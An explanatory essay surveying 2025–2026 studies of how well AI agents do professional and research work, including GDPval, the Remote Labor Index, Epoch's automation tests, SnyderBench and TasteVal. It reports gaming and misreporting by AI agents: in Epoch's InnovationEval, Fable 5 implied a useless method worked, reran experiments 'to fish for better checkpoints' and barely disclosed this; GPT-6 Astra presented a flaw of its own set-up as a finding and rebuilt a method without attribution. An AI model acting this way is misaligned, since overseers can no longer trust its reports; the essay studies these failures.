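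Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when this meant looking at a drawing or playing a game. Agents have become better at checking their work. In the GDPval paper, telling GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them raised the share of runs in which it did so from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five points. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can test the websites it builds and work directly in specialised software, and that it scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design.

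Broken files and missing parts have therefore probably become much rarer, since a model could hardly reach 41.3% if it still often delivered them. Of the four problems, poor quality is the most likely to persist. It is also closest to what professionals mean by judgment, because a logo or floor plan can meet every requirement in the brief and still be work no designer would hand over. These are inferences from the 2025 list, and only a new count of failures could confirm them.

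The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those that depend on a team, such as project management. The freelancers also supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for any missing material. Like GDPval, the index therefore provides little evidence of how well an agent can frame a task or gather context, and an agent that scored 100% could still be poor at finding out what a client wants.

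### Why the two scores are so far apart

In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 succeeded on 39% of GDPval's tasks but only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

Task length explains part of the difference. The median task in GDPval's published subset takes a professional five hours, less than half as long as the median freelance project. Within GDPval, the models' success rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The kind of work matters at least as much. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects include architecture and game development, where the 2025 agents often failed because they could not check their own work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as activities common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web.

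A client also needs every part of a project to be acceptable. Suppose a job has five parts, a model does each part acceptably 85% of the time, and the client rejects the job if any part is bad. If the failures are independent, the model completes 0.85⁵, or 44%, of such jobs. With a success rate of 39% on each part, it would complete less than 1%. Real projects do not divide so neatly, and it is a coincidence that 44% is close to the latest score. Still, the calculation shows how a model can do very well on tasks but poorly on projects, and how quickly its project score can rise once its task score is high.

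The evaluators may also have been stricter because they knew which work was the AI's. They agreed with one another 94% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders, but agreement was easy when nearly everything the agents delivered was plainly bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each assessment, which is enough to spot a truncated video but perhaps not a wrong assumption in a financial model. The 41.3% is therefore less reliable than the 2.5% was.

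*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a newer and stricter test, has over 1,000 long tasks in 55 fields, with verifiable results. Its researchers developed it with more than 250 industry experts. On the hardest tier, the average rate of full passes was below 1% in June 2026. AI companies advertise much higher scores, such as 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, because the test gives partial credit and a full pass requires a perfect score, as *AgentTime* (2026) explains. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained another 5.2 points, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Partial credit is a sensible way to track progress, but a client still needs a professional to finish a partly completed task.

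### How AI companies buy professional knowledge

The organizations that built these tests paid professionals for their expertise. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write GDPval tasks, and those it considered had to complete a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The experts' former employers include Goldman Sachs, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and Massachusetts General Hospital. They worked as paid contractors, and their pay did not depend on how the models performed. The freelancers who supplied work samples for the Remote Labor Index received $15 to $200 per sample, with an average of $41, for work that had typically earned them several times as much.

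The same kind of material can train a model as well as test it. A professional writes a task and a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's announcement says the company gave an experimental version of GPT-5 more training to see whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. OpenAI does not say how much of that training used experts' rubrics, but it says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". The Remote Labor Index team keeps 230 of its projects private so that no model can learn from them.

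Experts' tacit knowledge, meaning what they know but can't put into words, is a weaker barrier to automating their work than it was, as long as they can recognise good work when they see it. When Richard Susskind built a legal expert system in the 1980s, the expert had to explain how to apply the statute. To write a rubric, an expert only has to describe a good result, and in a blind comparison the grader only has to prefer one memo to another. People can often do that without being able to state the rules they follow.

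Rubrics miss some of what makes professional work good. Mazeika and colleagues tried them for their freelance projects and gave them up because a deliverable could satisfy the items on the list "yet fail professional standards". The problem was worst in design, but it could arise elsewhere. A memo on the software contract could earn every mark for finding the liability cap, quoting the notice period and explaining the appendix on data breaches without telling the director whether to sign.

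An AI grader can also score work wrongly. OpenAI's automated grader, which compares deliverables using a rubric, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. Agreement was lower when it judged work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own answers. A model trained against such a grader may learn to produce what the grader scores highly, which only roughly matches what a professional would accept.

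Some professional knowledge never reaches the AI companies. OpenAI told its experts to leave out confidential material and replaced any they included with realistic fictional data. Models can learn from these tasks what a competent contract memo contains, but not that a particular supplier always agrees to a lower price in December. Buying expertise therefore does little to weaken the context claim.

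GDPval weakens the argument that professionals will keep their jobs because AI needs people to frame tasks and check its work. The experts who write the tasks and rubrics do that framing and checking, as did the clinicians who refined AMIE's instructions. But they do it once, for a model that millions of people can use, and GDPval required a minimum of only five qualified professionals for each occupation.

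## Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI starts from a brief written by a professional. Employees usually have to find the right file themselves, learn what their employer likes and decide when a draft is ready to send. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested AI on its own staff's work under those conditions. Epoch publishes data, charts, short articles and interactive web tools, so the tests covered analysis, writing, programming and design.

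### Anson Ho's three tasks

In February 2026 the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI agents, and described the results in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He picked three tasks that Epoch's staff had already done and that he expected to be fairly hard for AI, then spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it alone. The agents failed all three.

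One task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty adjustable settings. Anthropic's Claude Code had the research paper, the original page and a description of every graph. It quickly built a working page, but some features were missing and many of the predictions were far from GATE's. The page showed much slower world economic growth than GATE does. Ho says most economists would probably find the wrong curve more plausible, because they doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. An odd dip in the growth rate might have made them suspicious, but the surest way to catch the error was to know GATE's own results.

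For the second task, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the topic, the survey data and links to earlier articles that showed the house style. The first draft had no graphs, skipped some of the survey's questions and explained results with unsupported claims. Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The next drafts fixed some problems but introduced new ones, and he concluded that it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

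The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. The work is tedious, takes Ho about two hours and requires hardly any professional judgment, yet the agents did very badly. Claude struggled even to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

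Ho then forecast when AI would manage each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the web page, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write well, because AI companies earn more from coding and because it is hard to train a model on writing when nobody can measure its quality reliably. The second reason resembles the practitioners' argument about judgment, though Ho treats it as a cause of delay. AI companies partly get around the measurement problem by paying experts to write rubrics and compare finished work.

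Even if his forecasts are right, Ho does not expect to lose his job in 2029, because people move on to whatever AI still cannot do. For example, Epoch's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If AI wrote better ones, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions. Ho thinks people can keep moving on in this way for surprisingly long, but he expects AI to take over the whole job in the end.

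### Eleven tasks and an employee's standard

In October 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

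Epoch's graders score the work by hand against a rubric of what the institute would expect from an employee doing the same task. The score is the share of rubric items the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch would be happy to let AI do the task.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the AI's submissions if an employee had handed it in. For example, suppose the rubric for a short research report has 20 items. The AI's report meets 13 of them, such as using the right data, linking to its sources and labeling the chart. The seven it misses include getting the main number right and drawing a conclusion that follows from the data. No editor would publish this report, even though it is correct on most points.

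They also warn against reading 65% as 65% of the way to automation, because the items the models get right first may be the easier ones. For instance, AI was good at suggesting promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Whether a 65% draft saves time depends on what is wrong with it. If an employee needs ten hours to write a report, two hours to check the AI's version and three hours to fix it, the AI has saved five hours. But if the error is in the analysis, the employee may have to redo the analysis, the charts and the text, and the two hours of checking are wasted. Ho was in that position with his article. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has affected the economy less than its test scores would lead people to expect.

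### What the models got wrong

The most revealing error came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set too low a limit on how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each model could use on a question. In 22% of the runs, the model used up its tokens working through the problem before it gave an answer. GPT-6 Astra's report presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, when they resulted from a flaw in its own set-up.

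This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose an experiment puts 100 questions to each of two models. Model A answers briefly, finishes every question and gets 70 right. Model B reasons for longer, runs out of tokens on 22 questions and gets 66 of the other 78 right. A would be reported as the winner, 70 to 66, although B was right on 85% of the questions it finished. B may be the better model, or the 22 unfinished questions may have been the hard ones. Finding out would require rerunning the experiment with a larger token budget.

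The data-science hiring test had a similar problem, because the agent invented the answers that its model then predicted. In both cases the code ran and the write-up was clear, but the main result was an artifact of the method. Someone who regularly experiments on language models would probably have suspected the token budget, because blank answers are a common sign that it is too low. This is good evidence for the checking claim, although it is only one error by one model.

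Fable 5.1 also failed at a design task that required taste. Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, but the model produced a cluttered chart with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The model had the data, but it lacked the tacit knowledge of what an Epoch designer would leave out, and it did not pick this up from the examples.

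The models generally did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and badly on open-ended ones that required judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

### The November results

Epoch tested newer models a few weeks later. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

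| Model | Tested | Average share of the rubric met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | About 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

Fable 5.2 missed about half as much of the rubric as its predecessor did in October, while OpenAI's newer model scored no higher than its older one.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits reinforce one another. Trying alternatives only improves a draft if the researcher can tell which version is best. A model that prefers its own draft has no reason to change it, and as a reviewer it may reject a better human version.

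Newer models may not lose this preference. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, to see how long such findings stay true. By September 2026, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared and 17 had weakened. Many of those that disappeared were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Only three findings had grown stronger, including the finding that models acting as judges favour their own output. The evidence is mixed, though, because an earlier finding that models prefer AI-written abstracts of research papers had reversed.

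If Epoch's results follow the same pattern, errors like the one with the token budget should become rare fairly soon, while poor judgment about quality should last longer. Difficulty coming up with original ideas may too. In InnovationEval, a separate Epoch test, AI agents tried to invent a new way of training models. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the gains of a method that people had devised (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

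### Why benchmark scores did not predict the quality of the work

Epoch also runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and the two tied on Epoch's own tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks.

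Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can be misleading about real work. Many benchmarks compare new models with older models rather than with people, so a record score may still be far below what an employer needs. Most also stick to tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models for the benchmark itself. Video games are an extreme case of easy grading. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at base difficulty in the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, in which a player always finds out whether a decision worked. The same model got no such feedback when it set its token budget too low.

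Ho made a similar criticism of GDPval in February. Models had matched its professionals, he wrote, but AI had had little effect on the economy, so GDPval was a poor early warning of automation. He blamed the need to run benchmarks quickly and automatically, which limits them to tidy tasks. That explanation only partly fits GDPval, because its tasks are tidy but its main results rely on grading by human experts. Slow adoption could also explain part of the gap Ho noticed, because a company may take years to reorganise around a tool that already works.

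### What Epoch has handed over

Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

This shows that a task AI can automate may differ only slightly from one it can't. The same model that can be trusted with a basic chart made the cluttered graphic. It can usually draw a chart once someone has decided what to show, but it was much worse at deciding what to leave out. A designer who mostly makes basic charts is therefore much more exposed to automation than one whose job is to decide what readers need to see, even if they have the same job title.

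In November, two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's staff regularly study such sites. In one report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Ben Cottier estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The result suggests that Epoch could give AI some work it would otherwise pay a contractor to do. It does not mean that AI could replace the employee who runs this research, because Epoch expects more of its employees than of its contractors.

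The same pattern could appear in other professions. Firms often send their best-defined work to freelancers and junior staff, so those people may lose tasks to AI well before employees with wider responsibilities do.

### How far to trust Epoch's results

Epoch is one small employer that chose the tasks, wrote the standard and graded the work, and its employees have a personal interest in whether AI can replace them. A different organisation might have accepted the cluttered chart. But employers decide whether to replace people by their own standards, so a test that uses the employer's standard is closer to the real decision than one that uses a neutral standard.

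The claim that no model passed any task is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks that AI can do. If it always does this, the models will fail every remaining task until none are left. A better measure of progress would be how many tasks Epoch removes each year.

The test is also small, with only 11 tasks. If Epoch weights them equally, a model that goes from half marks to full marks on one task raises its average score by about 4.5 points. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is equivalent to improvements of that size on nearly four tasks, which is probably too much to be chance. A gap of three or four points would mean very little, especially as each model had only one attempt per task in October.

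Those single attempts may also make AI look worse than it is. Employees rarely publish their first drafts, and Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments from colleagues. A new employee's first draft might not satisfy every item on the rubric either. But an employee learns from the comments and needs fewer of them next time. A model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can need the same correction again, unless somebody stores the corrections where the model will read them.

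Fable 5.2 does better on the Remote Labor Index, where it scores 41.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the index's standard as what a paying client would accept. If the model had a 41.3% chance of passing each of ten Epoch tasks, it would fail all ten only about once in 200 tries. So bad luck is unlikely to explain why it passed none, and either Epoch's tasks are harder or its standard is higher. Removing the chart task also accounts for a little of the difference.

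### Ethan Mollick's account of the same model

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who used Fable 5.2 before its public release, is more enthusiastic about the model than Epoch is but agrees about its main weakness (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but "jagged", meaning that it still falls well short of people in some parts of a task. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts.

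Mollick asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the service's first issues. Mollick, who regularly evaluates business plans, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. He supplied only a goal and the model defined the task, which is evidence against the framing claim. But he stopped before the business started, so nobody knows whether it would have found customers. The model estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success.

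Mollick also had the model recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and asked for something fun that did not punish the student. The first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was accurate but, in his words, joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game with bells to ring. Later, when he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations that ignored what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

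Mollick wonders whether the cause was a difference in taste, a weakness of the model or his own failure to say what he wanted. He had asked for fun at the start, so a vague request cannot fully explain the tests. Any student would have noticed that the website was dull, but seeing what was missing from the interpretations took some knowledge of Auden's criticism. Someone without that knowledge would probably have accepted them.

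His feedback also worked much better than Ho's had in February, when about forty comments were not enough to fix an article by Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but if models now correct a fault in minutes once somebody points it out, more of the remaining human work is noticing faults. That takes far less time than doing the work, so one person with good judgment could supervise as much work as several people used to produce.

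## Choosing research questions

When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a business, the model chose the idea, but he stopped before anyone could tell whether the idea was good. Researchers have to choose what to study at the start of every project, and a careful study of a question nobody cares about is worth little. If the framing claim is right, AI should be much worse at choosing a question than at working on one that an expert has chosen.

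### SnyderBench

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested this in political science. The advisor in the title is James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who advised Hall and has often written papers with him. Their test, SnyderBench, had four steps:

1. They showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.
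2. Each model wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. A proposal had to pair an important question with a research design that could answer it. This produced more than 260 usable proposals.
3. Graders compared proposals in pairs without knowing who had written them. A model had written one, and the other was a condensed version of a highly cited paper by Snyder. Some of the graders were AI models, and the rest were PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well.
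4. For each pair, the graders chose the design that would answer its own question more convincingly. They also chose the proposal that would teach us more about an important question in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

Suppose a proposal asks whether postal voting raises turnout. The older models in the test tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. If turnout is 62% in the states with postal voting and 55% in the rest, the policy seems to add seven points, but states where people already voted more may have been more likely to adopt it. A natural experiment is more convincing because it uses a rule or accident that sorted similar people into two groups, much as a lottery would. For example, one state might allow postal voting only in towns with fewer than 1,000 registered voters. Towns with 990 voters and towns with 1,010 are alike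 in nearly everything else, so if turnout is 54% just below the line and 50% just above it, postal voting probably explains the difference. Graders could find this design convincing and still think that we learn little about American politics from turnout in small towns.

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than he did. From January 2026, human and AI graders preferred the designs of almost all the new frontier models from both companies to his published ones. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, but the graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

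The models may lead on design partly because many of Snyder's papers are decades old. *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science* (Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026) found that studies using natural experiments and similar designs became more common between 2003 and 2023. A model trained on the newer literature therefore starts with an advantage. Snyder also had to make his designs work with real data, while a model can propose one that depends on a rule officials ignored or on turnout records nobody kept.

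The comparison of the questions' value put the models at a much greater disadvantage. It used the highly cited papers of Snyder, a famous scholar who presumably also had ideas that he dropped or that few people cited, while the models' proposals were included with little selection. The result therefore shows that AI chooses worse questions than one of the best people in the field did at his best, but not that it chooses worse questions than an ordinary political scientist, which is the comparison that matters for most jobs.

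### Whether graders can recognise a good question

The human graders did not consistently agree with one another about which questions were good, but this is compatible with the finding that the models' questions were worse. If two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70 of 100 pairs, and their choices are independent, they will agree in about 58 pairs by chance, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Both favor Snyder's questions, but they have no shared view of which of the models' questions are bad. Their preference could then come from something that all the condensed papers have in common, such as a more familiar kind of topic.

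AI companies can use experts' tacit knowledge to train models only if the experts can recognise good work. If political scientists can't recognise good research questions, a company has very little to train a model on.

Hall and Myers offer two explanations. One is that models may not yet grasp what makes political research important, which is hard to put into words. The other is that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field this fuzzy, which would leave models with no target to aim at. In that case, they suggest, a good question might be what the economist Alex Imas calls a "relational good", something we value because a person made it. That idea fits badly with their own test, because the graders didn't know which proposals came from a person. They could have favoured proposals for being human only if they guessed who wrote them, as GDPval's graders sometimes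 did.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on whether experts share a standard that AI could aim for. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments in which researchers had strong confidence. This figure compares researchers from different discussion pairs, so it can't be explained by one partner persuading the other. Some of the early disagreements had mundane causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal.

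So the quality of a research idea seems to be real but imprecise, at least in AI safety. Hall and Myers's graders might also have agreed more if they had talked first and been able to leave out the close calls.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed widely. Researchers agreed with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the strongest models of the summer. This supports the idea that models lack something experienced people have. But the margin of error is about ten points either way, and Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that addressed different research problems, so the gap may not last long.

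Most professionals need to ask questions that are useful to a client, rather than important to a whole field. When a lawyer asks what it would cost to leave a software contract after two years, the client can tell at once that this is worth knowing. It is harder to judge whether a question is important to political science, so an AI system may learn to choose useful questions for clients sooner than important research questions.

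### Matching a published invention

In machine learning, the field that studies how computers learn from data, it is easier to see whether a new idea works, because it either raises a score or doesn't. Owen and Bye used this in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, where agents had to match a human method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The method is a form of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge quantity of text.

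Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the existing technique, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, its gain was 35% of SDPO's. But its method slowed training considerably, and when Epoch compared results after similar running times, the gain fell to 15% of SDPO's. If SDPO raised a model's score from 50 to 60, for example, the agent's method would raise it to 51.5.

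Fable 5's technique didn't help at all, but Fable 5 implied in its write-up that it did. Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Suppose a method does nothing, so the true score stays at 50, and chance typically moves each run by two points. The best of ten runs will then score about 53 on average, and anyone who sees only that run will think the method works. The agents' reasoning shows they knew reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned its reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

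This supports the claim about checking, since Epoch's researchers had to go through each result to find out what the agents had achieved. It gives weaker support to the claim about framing, because people had already chosen the topic and the measure of success. The agents also lacked more than ideas, since they failed to match SDPO even when they had information about it. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method without attribution. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results.

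Epoch also chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. Many researchers working on post-training that year must have had ideas that failed, and a typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched SDPO either. Epoch has used only this paper so far, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Research by 936 agents

According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), a much larger study ran for twelve weeks and was reported in the November preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. In it, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People set the research topics, budgets and hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's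 work.

The researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 of the agents' papers and 202 similar papers by people, with the authors' names removed.

| Quality | Who scored higher | Difference on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | Agents | 2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | Agents | 2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | Agents | 1.27 |
| Novelty | People | 0.39 |
| Significance | People | 0.30 |

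People scored only slightly higher than the agents on novelty, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. The raters are also a weak point. In another part of the study, all 21 set-ups in which AI judged papers from their text alone failed a simple check that used scrambled words.

A second comparison, on how a model can keep learning without losing what it already knows (continual learning), found a much larger gap. The researchers compared the agents' 125 main studies with 166 human-written papers accepted by major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a way of stating the problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agents'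 studies. The agents mostly just diagnosed faults in tests they had built themselves.

Conference reviewers had already filtered the human papers, and they tend to want a new method that outperforms others. The agents' community came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported that the main hypothesis held up. These different incentives could explain some of the gap between 90% and 20%, but probably not all of it, especially since Maier reports that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into something others in the field could use.

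Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents still need human guidance. The study can't show how much that guidance contributed, because people chose the topics in every laboratory. Including a group of agents that chose their own topics would have tested the framing claim directly.

The agents did surprisingly well at checking work when they could run or read code, and found problems that an expert reviewer would have been pleased to catch. One agent, editing a journal that the agents had founded, read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a gap between the code and the claims in each. In one submission, the code overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent audited its own paper, found that the answers had leaked into its test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy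 fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

Agents that read only the text of a paper were much worse reviewers. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections mentioned the limitation. The agents also misread their own results, once plotting thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in an AI's ability to improve itself. GPT-6 Astra had made a similar mistake at Epoch, when it reported its own token limit as a discovery.

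### The finding that AI beats the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study from the research organisation P-Zero, seems to contradict this. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has better "experimental research taste" than expert researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they gave every participant a fixed problem, so the study did not test the ability to pick one.

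TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate Claude model writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing time or five days have passed. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coding assistant and no other AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

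The main measure compares how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert's best result took 40 hours and the model matched it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the expert's best result, the multiplier is based on how long the expert took to match the model's best. OpenAI's older o1 model has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert needed only about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

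Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so it could reach the expert's result in roughly 17 hours. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its margin of error includes 1, so it may be no better than the expert. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

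Hall and Myers go too far in citing Jaffe and Sherburn's test as evidence about AI's ability to direct its own research. Jaffe and Sherburn published an example task, not used in the test itself, that shows the problem. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages to train a small model, and every language counts equally in the score. Only 12 million tokens of Zulu are available, so giving Zulu an equal share means repeating the same text between four and five times. Deciding whether that is worthwhile takes skill, but someone else had already decided that the choice of training text was worth studying and chosen how to measure success.

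When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried the tasks without the scoring method, so they might have done worse too. Still, one would expect this drop if the models' success depended partly on someone telling them what counts as a good result.

A Claude model sorted 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so a week-long task on one chip may be a poor test of inventiveness. The experts were better at telling real improvements from luck, which was also a problem in InnovationEval. The strongest of them began by measuring how much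 results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a company could run about thirty model attempts for the price of one expert attempt. When somebody has already stated a problem clearly, the argument that experts are needed to frame it now does little to protect them from being replaced in designing the experiments.

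Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a model that forecasts AI progress. The chance that better research taste alone would make AI progress accelerate by itself rose from 51% to 88%, and the typical date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that AI's ability to pick problems improves as fast as its ability to design experiments. SnyderBench gives some reason to doubt that, since AI models' designs overtook Snyder's in January 2026 but their questions still lagged behind his in November. The assumption matters less in mathematics, where people have already written down many of the problems they want solved.

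## Open problems in mathematics solved from short prompts

In 2026, OpenAI gave about 4,000 open mathematics problems to an AI model that it had not released. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they were arranged in 372 groups, one for each problem the model had solved or made progress on. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service.

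In the days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed it in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of all the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with the failures included.

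The best-known result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that the outer eighth on each side contains no zeros, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Another October result settles whether there is a general procedure for determining which equations have solutions in fractions, a question open since mathematicians answered the whole-number version in 1970.

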